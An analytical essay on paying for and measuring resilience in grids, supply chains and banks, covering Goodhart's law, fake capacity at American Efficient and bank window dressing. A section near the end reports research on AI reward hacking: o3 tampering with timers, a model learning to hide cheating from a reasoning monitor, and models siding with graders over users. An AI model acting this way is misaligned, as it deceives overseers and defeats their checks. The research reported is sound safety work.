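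Its weakness is the choice of hours. If all 60 fall on hot summer afternoons, a plant that freezes every February still gets full payment. The operator could instead choose the hours when reserves were lowest, but owners could then predict their income less well, so a lender might refuse to finance a plant.

### Insurance as a reward for precaution

Business-interruption insurance pays a company for profit it loses while it can't operate. A contingent version covers losses caused by a disruption at a supplier. In theory, such insurance could also pay for slack, because an insurer can charge less to a company that takes precautions.

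Suppose a factory would lose 100 if its only supplier shut down, which has a 2% chance of happening each year. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses, insuring the full loss costs 2 a year. A backup supplier costs 1 a year and cuts the chance of a stoppage to 0.5%, which lowers the premium to 0.5. The factory therefore saves 1.5 a year on insurance by spending 1 on the backup supplier.

Some legal scholars object that the factory would have saved the same 1.5 a year on average without insurance, and that premiums of this kind only undo the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. They are right about an owner who already weighs the risk properly. But many managers see no loss in 49 years out of 50. A premium puts the risk into their accounts every year, so it could improve the decisions of managers who had been ignoring that risk.

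The same scholars' objection about harm to others is harder to answer. An insurer covers only the policyholder's loss, so the premium doesn't reflect losses to anyone else. For example, if the utility with no spare transformers bought one, its premium would fall by at most 0.4 a year, which is less than the spare costs. Households also can't easily insure themselves against the high prices that follow a shortage.

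Insurance can also weaken the pressure on suppliers to be reliable. Without insurance, the factory would pay up to 2 a year more for a supplier that never shut down. If it has full cover at a premium that doesn't depend on the supplier, it has no reason to pay extra. An insurer could prevent this by inspecting suppliers and adjusting the premium. Car insurers can adjust premiums using accident records or live driving data, but it is much harder to check whether a distant parts maker keeps spare machines.

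Insurers are also reluctant to cover events that hit many policyholders at once, such as pandemics, natural disasters and very large cyberattacks. If 1,000 factories each face an independent 2% risk of losing 100, the insurer collects 2,000 a year and will rarely have more than 35 claims, which would cost 3,500. If the same shock stops all the factories, the insurer owes 100,000 in one year and would need a huge reserve of its own to pay. Insurance therefore works best for losses like a fire in one factory, and is least available for shocks where slack across the whole economy is most needed.

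### Penalties for failing to supply

A customer can write the cost of a shortage into its contract with a supplier. This might help, for example, with generic injectable drugs. The economist Anaïs Galdin studied recurring US shortages of these drugs between 2002 and 2019 and concluded that manufacturers cause substantial harm by using less reliable factories. When one factory stops, the others can't quickly make up the difference because their capacity is fixed in the short run. Prices rise in a shortage, but regulatory barriers slow new producers.

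Galdin used an economic model to estimate what would happen if manufacturers had to pay for shortages. Prices would rise modestly, shortages would fall sharply, and consumers would be better off overall.

An example with invented numbers shows how a small price increase could have a large benefit. A manufacturer's sales of a drug total 10 a year. By spending 1 more a year, it could use a factory with a 2% yearly chance of a shortage instead of 10%. A shortage loses the manufacturer 3 in sales and does 50 worth of harm to patients.

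| | No penalty | Penalty of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the better factory | 1 | 1 |
| Manufacturer's average saving from it | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| Does the manufacturer use it? | No | Yes |
| Patients' average yearly loss | 5 | 1 |

The manufacturer's costs rise by about 1 a year, counting the occasional penalty and the sales it no longer loses. If it passes on the full increase, the price rises by 10%, and patients avoid an average loss of 4. The penalty is much smaller than the harm to patients because it only has to be large enough to make the better factory worthwhile.

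Galdin's result comes from a model rather than a trial of such penalties, so whether it holds in practice depends on how manufacturers respond. Some might stop making a drug that earns them little, which would leave fewer factories to share the risk. A penalty also works only if it applies during the disaster it is meant for, and many Texas gas producers avoided paying in 2021 by claiming force majeure.

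### Reserved capacity

A customer can instead pay in advance for part of a supplier's capacity, whether or not it later uses that capacity. Capponi and colleagues favor ordering in advance because it gives the supplier a steady income in return for keeping the capacity available.

Reservations can also reveal a shortage before it happens. The ten factories all planned to switch to the same backup supplier, which had room for only two. Without contracts, each factory may believe it is protected. If they have to reserve the capacity, an honest supplier will sell it only twice, and the other eight will learn that they need to pay for more or keep their own stock. But a dishonest supplier that expects no disaster could sell the same capacity to all ten.

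### What customers can buy

Paying for slack works best when the buyer can check it before a disaster. A grid operator can order a power plant to start on a cold morning, and a drug buyer can ask to see a second production line. It is harder to check that staff will be available. A hospital could pay an agency to have 50 nurses ready for an epidemic, but the agency may have promised the same nurses to other hospitals, and some of them will be ill.

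Physical reserves are also more dependable than a promise of money when a crisis hits everyone at once. Insurance can replace the profit a factory loses after a fire, but in a pandemic neither an insurance payout nor a supplier's penalty payment can provide masks that nobody has made.

Unplanned slack is almost impossible to buy. During the Covid pandemic, staff in French hospitals found reserves of energy and time that no contract could have specified. A firm can prepare for shocks it hasn't thought of by holding cash or paying a bank for the right to borrow, but that helps only if someone can sell it the goods it lacks.

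Even when a buyer can verify that the slack exists, it may not want to pay for the benefit to others. PJM can spread the cost of spare capacity across every electricity supplier in its region because they all depend on the same grid. A chip shortage also affects people who buy used cars, but nobody could charge all of them for spare chip capacity.

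## Can resilience be written into an automated planner's objective?

A planning program keeps a buffer only if its constraints require one or its objective rewards one. People who want a buffer can impose a hard constraint, penalize shortages, or add an extra penalty for losses in the worst cases. The utility that could hold up to ten spare transformers might use any of these methods.

A hard constraint might require at least ten spares, whatever they cost. Someone has to choose the number and decide when the program may break the rule. Without an exception, a hospital's program required to reserve four intensive-care beds would keep them empty even while patients were dying for lack of one.

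A price on shortage adds the cost of each missing spare, multiplied by the chance of a storm, to the objective. Someone has to decide whose losses to count, because the program holds no spares when the price is the utility's own loss of 20 per missing spare, and ten when it is society's loss of 200. A charge for tail losses gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, so someone has to decide which outcomes those are and how much weight to add.

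| Form | What a person has to decide | Spares held if the records contain no storm |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | The number of spares, and when the program may go below it | 10 |
| Price on shortage | The cost of each missing spare, and whose losses it covers | 0 |
| Charge for tail losses | Which outcomes count as the worst, and their weight | 0 |

The last column assumes that the program estimates the chance of a storm from past frequency, so after 30 years without a storm it multiplies any price or weight by zero. Laplace's rule would make the program keep spares again, but a person has to decide to use it.

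Whoever writes a constraint doesn't need to know how likely an event is, but does have to imagine it. ERCOT's worst-case scenario for the winter of 2021 included less than half of the outages that occurred at gas, coal and nuclear plants, according to Cramton, so Texas could have met a rule based on that scenario and still had blackouts.

### The Texas reserve adder

From 2014 until December 2025, Texas added an amount to the price of electricity when reserves ran low. ERCOT (2015) defines this reserve adder as the chance that reserves will fall below a minimum level, multiplied by the difference between the value of lost load and the current energy price. If the value of lost load is $5,000 per megawatt-hour, the energy price is $50 and the chance is 2%, the adder is 0.02 × (5,000 − 50), or $99. A plant that would have earned $50 per megawatt-hour earns $149. If the chance rises to 20%,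 the adder rises to $990, so owners have more reason to keep plants ready as the grid gets closer to a shortage.

ERCOT estimated the chance of a shortage by comparing the reserves it had forecast an hour ahead with the reserves it actually had, then fitting a normal curve to the errors (ERCOT (2024)). A normal curve suits everyday surprises, such as wind dropping faster than expected, but is less suitable for disasters because it gives very large errors a tiny probability. Under that curve, an error at least five standard deviations above the average would occur about once in 400 years of hourly forecasts. The adder could pay a plant for running during a freeze, but its formula didn't estimate how likely a freeze was the next winter.

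### Reserves inside the dispatch program

ERCOT replaced the adder on 5 December 2025, when it began using a new dispatch system (ERCOT, 2025). The old program selected which plants should supply energy, while reserves mostly stayed as the previous day's market had assigned them. The new one sets energy and reserves together every five minutes, using what Drake's *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* (2026) calls a "unified objective function". The energy price now includes the value of any shortage, so there is no separate adder to report, according to Potomac Economics' *ERCOT IMM Monthly Reports to PUCT* (2026).

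The objective now contains a demand curve for each kind of reserve. Under the rules in ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2025), each of the first 3,000 MW is worth at least $5,000 per megawatt-hour, and the most valuable kind is worth about $9,050. Beyond 3,000 MW, another megawatt is worth roughly $5,000 times the chance that reserves will fall below 3,000 MW, so a 2% chance gives $100. The formula no longer subtracts the energy price, since the program compares energy with reserves directly.

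Suppose the program can free up a megawatt of reserve by running a different plant that costs $60 more. It does so if the reserve is worth $100, but not if it is worth $40. The program minimizes cost in both cases, and it keeps slack that is worth more than it costs.

Because the 3,000 MW minimum has a price, the program can go below it in an emergency, which avoids the last-taxi problem. ERCOT still uses hard constraints for other dangers. For instance, its day-ahead program must keep power line flows within limits even if certain listed failures occur.

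Shortage prices have stayed minimal since the switch to the new curves because reserves are plentiful. Reserves averaged over 11,000 MW in 2025, compared with about 5,000 MW from 2016 to 2022, mostly because companies had installed more solar panels and batteries. The old adder averaged $7.46 in 2021 but only 2 cents in 2025. McDonald (2026), who leads the independent team that monitors the Texas market, reports these figures in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT*. McDonald argues that ERCOT now holds too much in reserve, which lowers energy prices and could discourage companies from building plants that Texas will need later.

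ERCOT replies that batteries run out and that wind and sunshine vary. The two sides also measure risk differently. ERCOT IMM's *Comments on ERCOT’s 2026 AS Methodology* (2025) compares how much reserve each side would need to keep its chosen risk down to 10%. The monitor looks at the risk of a blackout, using forecast errors over one hour, while ERCOT looks at the risk of having to declare a "Watch", an earlier warning stage, using errors over six hours. Better software can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides disagree about what to protect against.

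In July 2026, ERCOT found that errors in its model had set the required amounts of two kinds of reserve about 3,700 MW too low on average (*Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology*, 2026). It reported no reliability problems as a result. One reason was that the dispatch program bought more of one kind than the plan required, because that kind was cheap relative to its demand curve. The price partly made up for the faulty minimum, which is a good argument for using both a price and a minimum.

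The mistake also gives McDonald's view some support, since the grid ran for about seven months, including during Winter Storm Fern, with lower requirements than ERCOT had intended. But seven months is a short test of protection against rare events, and new batteries had given the grid more spare capacity than ERCOT expected.

### Charging for the worst cases

Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of years. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) presented a way to optimize investment portfolios with it. In 100 typical years, the utility would have two storms, each costing it 20 per missing spare. The worst five years would include both storms, so they would lose a total of 40 per missing spare, an average of 8 a year.

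An older measure, value at risk, would miss the storm. At the 95% level, it is the smallest amount that losses do not exceed in at least 95% of years. Since 98% of years have no storm, that amount is zero, and a limit on value at risk would give the utility no reason to buy a spare.

Now suppose the utility's objective also includes the average storm loss in the worst 5% of years, multiplied by a weight w. Each missing spare then adds 0.4 + 8w to the objective, while holding a spare costs 1. If w is above 0.075, the best plan changes from no spares to ten, even though the objective includes only the utility's own losses.

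### Reservoirs in Brazil

Brazil uses a charge of this kind to plan its electricity supply, much of which comes from hydropower. The planning model decides how much water to use now and how much to keep as a buffer against drought by burning fuel in other plants. In 2013, officials compared ways to make the model more cautious and found that conditional value at risk offered the best balance between security and cost, according to CNPE, the national council on energy policy.

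Miguel (2025) explains that people have to set two numbers, the share of outcomes that count as the worst and the weight those outcomes get in the objective. CPAMP, the government commission responsible for the models, began with 50% and 25%, so the objective was three-quarters the average cost of all outcomes plus one-quarter the average cost of the worst half. Brazil later used 25% and 35%, and since January 2025 it has used 15% and 40%.

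Applying these settings to the utility shows how much the choice can matter.

| Share of outcomes counted as the worst | Weight | Cost of each missing spare in the objective | Spares held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.82 | 0 |
| 15% | 40% | 1.31 | 10 |

But the latest change did not make Brazil's plans more cautious. Officials had found that, with the old settings, a new version of the model produced plans that were too risky. According to CMSE, the committee that monitors the power sector, 15% and 40% in the new version are equivalent to 25% and 35% in the old one. A company that upgrades its planning software may likewise lose slack even if it keeps the same settings.

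In 2025, CMSE heard that, of the pairs at least as cautious as the existing model, this one needed the least spending on fuel-burning plants. After a public consultation in early 2026, the committee judged that the pair still came closest to the current level of caution. System service charges, which partly pay for plants that operators run outside the model's plan, had fallen, and the committee took this as a sign that the current level was realistic. The charges may have fallen because operators were overruling the model less often, but good rainfall could also have reduced them.

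CT PMO/PLD's *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais* (2026) describes a minimum operating volume for reservoirs as the Brazilian model's main protection besides the tail charge.

### Time to recover and time to survive

A carmaker can't sensibly estimate the chance of a fire or flood at each of thousands of suppliers. In the early 2010s, David Simchi-Levi and colleagues worked with Ford on a method that doesn't require those estimates. It compares two lengths of time for each supplier's site. Time to recover is how long the site would need to restore full production after a disruption, and time to survive is how long the carmaker could keep meeting demand without it. If the time to survive is shorter, the carmaker will lose production when the site is disrupted.

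A program removes one site from a model of the supply chain and finds the best response using the remaining stock and capacity. Suppose a factory uses 100 parts a week, has 300 in stock and can get 50 a week from another supplier. Its stock falls by 50 a week, so its time to survive is six weeks. If the lost site needs eight weeks to recover, the factory needs another 100 parts in stock. A planner could add the constraint that every time to survive must be at least as long as the time to recover, then look for the cheapest mix of stock and backup suppliers that meets it.

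Ford often bought relatively little from the supplier sites where a disruption could do the most damage, so a manager who ranked suppliers by spending would have overlooked them. The valves whose shortage stopped Toyota's production in 1997 were also cheap. Toyota could have found the gap by comparing a few days' supply with a wait of more than two weeks, without estimating the chance of a fire. Its later rule for chips uses much the same idea, setting the stock according to how long new ones take to arrive.

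The method finds gaps but doesn't determine which ones are worth closing. Toyota would have spent far too much if it had held ten days' stock of every part, so someone still has to judge how likely or damaging each disruption would be. Removing one site at a time also misses events like the 2011 earthquake, which damaged many suppliers at once. A program can remove a whole region instead, but someone has to think to request it.

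### An objective that counts everything

Planners tend to use up whatever their objective leaves out, but putting everything in the objective doesn't always protect it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the agent values meals highly enough, it buys the cheapest ingredients and gives up satisfaction completely.

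Their Theorem 6.1 applies whenever the feasible amount of each attribute is limited. It implies that, for any plan in which no attribute can be increased without reducing another, some proxy that rewards more of every attribute ranks that plan highest. Using a proxy that rewards every attribute therefore guarantees a result only as good as the worst such plan.

The factory example shows how wrong the weights have to be. The true value is still throughput plus spare capacity, and the resource limit is unchanged, but the proxy now counts throughput several times over.

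| Weight on throughput (spare capacity counts as 1) | Throughput | Spare capacity | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 |
| 9 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Overweighting throughput by a factor of three loses only about 0.4, and the planner gives up all its spare capacity only at a factor of 19. This is fairly reassuring for factories of this kind, where each extra unit of throughput uses more resources than the last. The utility's problem is much more sensitive to the weights because every spare is worth the same. Lowering the tail weight from 0.08 to 0.07 reduces the number of spares from ten to zero.

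Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that anyone is likely to choose one. The more general worry about imperfect objectives also has a good reply, because a proxy that is close to the true value for every plan is safe. Suppose the proxy is off by at most 0.1 for each plan. The plan it ranks highest may be worth 0.1 less than its score, and the best plan may be worth 0.1 more than its own score, so the planner's choice can be worth at most 0.2 less than the best plan.

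An objective that matches people's values almost everywhere can still fail, because the planner may choose a state where the two differ. Cross and colleagues describe a railroad junction with two trains and four possible switch settings. An agent's values match people's on three settings, but it chooses the fourth, in which the trains crash, because it gives that setting the highest value. They also prove that, when the possible states vary continuously, a proxy can be nearly right in almost all of them and still lead to the worst one.

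Tests on ordinary days can miss errors in how a plan accounts for disasters, so a company should also test its plans against simulated storms and supplier failures. However, it can't test for disasters nobody has imagined.

### Revising the objective

People can also correct an objective after seeing its results, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose. In their model, people review the plan at regular intervals and either keep the objective, replace it or switch the planner off.

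Suppose the factory has 4 units of throughput and 2 of spare capacity, for a true value of 6. Spare capacity is the better use of resources, so people tell the planner to increase it. If they review the plan after each extra unit, the value is 6.58 at the first review. Spare capacity still looks better, so they continue, and the value falls back to 6 because the planner has gone past the best plan. People can notice the turning point sooner if they review the plan more often. With a review after every half unit, the value rises to 6.34, 6.58 and then 6.62, at which point throughput becomes the better use of resources and they can change the objective.

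Repeatedly revising the planner's objective works only if the planner doesn't waste resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the planner might destroy a lot of spare capacity for a tiny gain in throughput, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. They also prove that if it leaves alone every attribute not in the current objective, repeated revisions eventually lead to the best plan. In either case, the planner must not interfere with people's ability to change its objective.

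Revising the objective is harder when the benefit is protection from rare events, because the utility's manager sees the cost of ten spares every year but may not see a storm for decades. If the manager revised the objective to fit those results, the weight on storms would fall until the plan included no spares. Reviews need to include simulated disasters and near misses as well as last year's costs.

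A disaster can push the objective in opposite directions. After the 2021 storm, Texas raised the minimum level of reserves in its adder formula from 2,000 MW to 3,000 MW, which made the adder larger at any given level of reserves. But it also cut the value of lost load from $9,000 to $5,000. With an energy price of $50 and a 2% chance of a shortage, this cut alone lowered the adder from $179 to $99.

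### Choosing a costly weight

A firm doesn't always need a tail charge to keep a buffer. The firm that sold its idle machines would have kept them if its planner's objective had included the average loss from a shock, because that loss fell on its own shareholders.

The utility is different because others bear most of the damage. A weight above 0.075 raises the utility's expected cost from 4 to 10 a year and lowers society's from 40 to 10. The utility's owners might accept that if they strongly disliked large losses, or if a lender or regulator insisted. Otherwise they have little reason to choose such a weight, and a utility facing competitors could lose customers by doing so.

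Even when the utility adopts it, the weight is only a rough substitute for counting other people's losses. It happens to produce the right number of spares here, ten, but it would produce the same number if storms harmed no one except the utility. A shortage price of 200 would count those losses directly, although it would cost the utility just as much.

In Texas and Brazil, the planner covers a whole grid, and public bodies decide how cautious it should be. Texas regulators set the value of lost load. In Brazil, a 2024 resolution from the national energy policy council authorized the monitoring committee to approve changes in the level of risk aversion, according to CT PMO/PLD. A later resolution, CMSE (2025), set the procedure for that year's decision, including a public consultation. Electricity customers share the cost of caution, so no supplier loses business by being the only cautious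 one. Miguel compares the Brazilian settings to a central bank's interest rate and notes that changes to the country's inflation target require at least 36 months' notice.

Competing manufacturers have no such body to set their weights. A manager under pressure to cut costs could lower a tail weight from 0.08 to 0.07 in a few seconds, and the next plan would be to sell all ten spares.

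## What happens when a resilience measure becomes the target?

A regulator could overrule the utility's manager by requiring ten spare transformers and checking that they exist. The utility would then have a reason to find the cheapest way to pass the check, perhaps by keeping ten old transformers that no longer work.

Charles Goodhart described the general problem in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975), when he worked at the Bank of England. Officials had found a stable relationship between interest rates and the demand for money, but it broke down once they relied on it to control the money supply. Goodhart concluded that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a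 target.

The factory's planner used up spare capacity because the proxy it optimized didn't count it. Goodhart's law also applies to what Neth calls a correlated proxy, something people don't value for itself but that usually accompanies something they do value. A grid's reserve margin is an example, because regions with plenty of spare plants tend to have few blackouts, at least while owners build plants they expect to run. Once someone pays for the margin itself, an owner can profit from capacity that counts toward it but fails in a storm.

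A firm can falsify a resilience measure, meet the target only when somebody checks, or meet it all year in a way that no longer protects anyone.

### Faking the measure

In 2009, PJM began letting energy savings compete with power plants in its capacity auctions, because lowering demand can do the same job as a plant. American Efficient sold such savings from 2014. In April 2026, FERC found that the savings were "fake capacity" and ordered the company and its affiliates to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million.

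According to FERC, American Efficient bought sales data on efficient products from stores and manufacturers, then claimed the savings as its own. When a Home Depot customer bought a refrigerator for $10,619, American Efficient paid the store 15 cents. It didn't require the store to lower the price or promote the product, and it had no contract with the customer. It made similar claims for more than a billion items and received about $500 million from PJM, or less than 50 cents an item. In some years, about a third of what it sold in one market came from products that stores had sold before they had any agreement with American Efficient, so its payments can't have caused those sales.

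The company denies wrongdoing and argues that FERC misunderstood its contracts and measurement methods, and that PJM approved its participation more than 30 times, according to Carolina Journal's *Durham energy firm files bankruptcy after $1.1B FERC fraud order*. In 2024 it complained that regulators were singling it out for what PJM's market monitor called "standard industry practice", Utility Dive reported. The monitor had made similar allegations against nine other companies.

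This defense is partly valid as a criticism of PJM, which for years paid for savings without establishing who had caused them, but it does less to excuse American Efficient. FERC found that the company misled PJM about its business and decided not to mention that the grid operators in New England and the Midwest had already disqualified it.

The case isn't over. American Efficient filed for bankruptcy on 18 July, and in August PJM asked the bankruptcy court to replace the company's management with a trustee (Stretto, *American Efficient*, 2026). To enforce an unpaid penalty, FERC has to go to a federal court, which would examine the facts afresh. PJM has stopped buying energy savings in its auctions, and an appeals court upheld that decision in February (Troutman Energy Report, *DC Circuit Upholds PJM's Sunset of EER Participation in Capacity Auctions*, 2026).

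FERC's findings show that customers paid for savings that would have happened anyway, but not how many power plants PJM went without as a result.

### Meeting it only on the day

Banks must hold a minimum amount of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, relative to their total assets. Suppose the minimum is 3% and a bank has capital of 3 and assets of 120, a ratio of 2.5%. The bank can report exactly 3% by shedding 20 of assets on the last day of the quarter and taking them back the next morning, a practice bankers call window dressing.

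In *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015), Benjamin Munyan studied daily records of a large US market for repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds. Between 2008 and 2014, banks from outside the United States cut their borrowing there by an average of $170 billion at the end of every quarter, about a tenth of the market, then increased it again. European banks, many of which reported their ratios as of the last day of the quarter, accounted for much of the drop. US banks reported an average over the quarter and had no comparable drop. That contrast is good evidence that the reporting rule was responsible, because a bank's need to borrow doesn't disappear at the end of every quarter.

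A power plant's owner can also set the plant up specially for a test. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions* describes a settlement with the owner of a plant in Far Rockaway, New York, that runs mainly during peak demand. FERC's staff determined that between 2020 and 2023 the owner ran capability tests in configurations that differed from expected operations, failed to tell the grid operator when the plant could produce less than usual, and sold more capacity than it had.

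### Meeting it without the protection

International rules also require banks to hold less capital for safe loans than for risky ones. From 2007, German banks could estimate the risk with their own statistical models, once supervisors had approved the models. If the rule requires capital of 8% of risk-weighted loans, and a bank's model cuts the weight on its loans from 100% to 50%, the bank needs capital of only 4% of those loans instead of 8%.

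| | Weight of 100% | Weight of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 8 | 8 |
| Loans the bank can make | 100 | 200 |
| Reported capital ratio | 8% | 8% |
| Capital left if 5% of the loans are lost | 3 | −2 |

The bank complies every day in both columns. If the loans really are half as risky, the lower weight is reasonable. But if the model is wrong, the bank has lost half its buffer without any change in the reported ratio.

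Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested the models in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), using records of individual German loans. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the old fixed weights. For loans under the models, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had estimated. At that rate of error, a bank that expected 1% of its borrowers to default would have seen 1.5 to 2% default. Loans made under the models also defaulted more often than those under the old rules, although they required less capital.

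The banks charged higher interest on the loans made under the models, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. They also understated risk more when they had more to gain. These patterns are stronger evidence of gaming than low estimates alone, which could be an honest mistake, particularly just before a financial crisis. But they don't show whether anyone set out to deceive supervisors. A bank that tries several reasonable models and keeps the one requiring the least capital could understate risk in the same way.

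### Does AI make this worse?

AI developers train models by having a grader, usually another program, score their work. There is good evidence that models learn to exploit the grader. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, it sometimes tampered with the timer instead. METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user wanted, and it answered no each time.

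*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Bowen Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned during training to make programs quit before the tests could fail. A second AI that read the model's written reasoning caught most of this. When the researchers also penalized the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

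Neither result shows whether a model is aiming at the grader's approval or has only picked up bad habits. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) came closer to separating the two. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training sided more with the grader. That fits Goodhart's law well, since the models followed the measure more closely as the pressure on it increased. But the evidence comes from one training run, and the researchers planted the beliefs themselves.

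All of this evidence comes from training and testing language models. Applying it to software that plans grids or supply chains is an inference, and a stronger one for some planners than for others. The Texas dispatch program solves fixed equations and has no way to tamper with the meters. A planner trained on a simplified picture of the world could come to rely on the simplification, as Alibaba's might on fixed delivery times. The evidence would apply best to a language model that both manages a buffer and reports on it.

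AI could also make gaming easier, even if it does exactly what people ask. A bank could have an AI system search thousands of risk models for the approved type that needs the least capital. Regulators could use the same tools to search contracts and sales records, so it is hard to say who would gain more. But regulators might lose the testimony of employees who object to a scheme. FERC's case against American Efficient relied partly on testimony from a former policy director who had called the company's business "at best unethical" and later resigned (the company calls her a disgruntled employee). If software found a similar scheme, its written reasoning might be the only evidence, and developers can accidentally train a model to conceal its reasoning.

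### Unannounced tests

The simplest way to counter window dressing is to check on a day the firm can't predict. A bank that meets the minimum only on four reporting days a year would fail a check on 99% of days. Averaging every day's figures also works. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages for the measures that determine how much extra capital the largest banks need. The main drawback is more frequent reporting.

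A four-hour test of the standby plant that burns $100 of fuel per megawatt-hour would cost $400 per megawatt, compared with $100,000 a year to own the plant. A test on a mild day can't show whether the plant would freeze in severe cold. A test during a severe freeze is more informative, but a fault could take the plant out of service when the grid most needs it. Similarly, a realistic hospital drill takes staff away from patients, and a regulator would not start a run on a bank to test it.

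Keeping the scoring code secret may also help when testing AI models. METR found that o3 cheated over 40 times as often on tasks where it could see all the scoring code as on another set of tasks, though the two sets also differed in other ways.

### Penalties after real events

Regulators can avoid artificial tests by paying or penalizing firms for what they do in a real emergency. In October 2026, FERC conditionally approved tougher penalties in the Midwestern market, MISO, for customers and small generators that fail to relieve the grid as promised. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties for nonperforming demand-side resources* that two commissioners urged the parties to watch whether the rules also drive out good performers. A factory that could cut its demand nine times out of ten might leave the market to avoid being penalized for the tenth, and the grid would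 lose a useful buffer.

Basing a resilience measure on real events doesn't protect it if performance during those events is estimated. American Efficient received a $26 million bonus for supposedly saving energy during Winter Storm Elliott, according to INDY Week. Those savings had to be estimated because, unlike a power plant's output, the electricity customers would have used if they had bought different refrigerators can't be metered.

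Regulators also have to be able to collect the penalties. In its bankruptcy filing, American Efficient reported assets of $1 million to $10 million and liabilities of about $1.4 billion. Stretto, a bankruptcy services firm, lists assets of $400 million, perhaps because it counts affiliates. Even $400 million is well under half of what FERC ordered the group to pay. Regulators can demand collateral in advance, as PJM (2025) did from an American Efficient subsidiary after Elliott, but this ties up money that honest firms could spend on their buffers.

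The hardest problem is how long regulators must wait to find out whether a plant is reliable. If a bad plant fails in half of all severe storms, and such a storm has a 2% chance of happening each year, a regulator who wanted a 95% chance of seeing it fail would need about five storms, which would take about 250 years on average. One storm tests hundreds of plants at once, so regulators can quickly learn that a type of plant is unreliable in that kind of weather. But they learn much less about any single owner, and nothing about other kinds of disaster.

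### Several measures at once

A second measure can limit the damage from gaming the first. If the bank in the table persuaded its supervisor to accept a weight of 25%, it could make loans of 400 with capital of 8. A separate requirement for capital of at least 3% of total assets, whatever their risk, would limit its loans to 267, however much it adjusted its model.

But banks have window-dressed this second kind of requirement at the end of the quarter. It also requires as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, so a bank close to the limit has a reason to hold fewer of the liquid assets that the liquidity ratio calls for. Several measures work best together when they depend on different information. American Efficient submitted calculations of its savings, verification reports and statements about its contract rights, but all of these came from the company itself. A FERC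 commissioner, David LaCerte, described the verification reports as "designed to appear compliant".

### Auditors with no stake

The best evidence for independent auditors comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from independence. Someone also has to pay for the common fund and the rechecks.

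Pollution is easier to measure than resilience, because an auditor can sample a chimney's emissions today. An auditor of a bank's risk model has to judge losses that haven't happened, and needs to understand the model about as well as the people who built it. The auditor also needs a clear standard. PJM (2026) told FERC that the standard for its audits of American Efficient's subsidiary would remain in question until the courts ruled.

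Auditors have a large advantage over penalties for failure because they can act before a disaster. The independent monitors of PJM and MISO referred American Efficient to FERC after becoming skeptical of its business model. But a finding helps only if it reaches whoever is paying. New England's grid operator concluded in August 2019 that the company's program had no discernible benefit. American Efficient kept that conclusion from PJM, which went on paying, and FERC's order came more than six years later.
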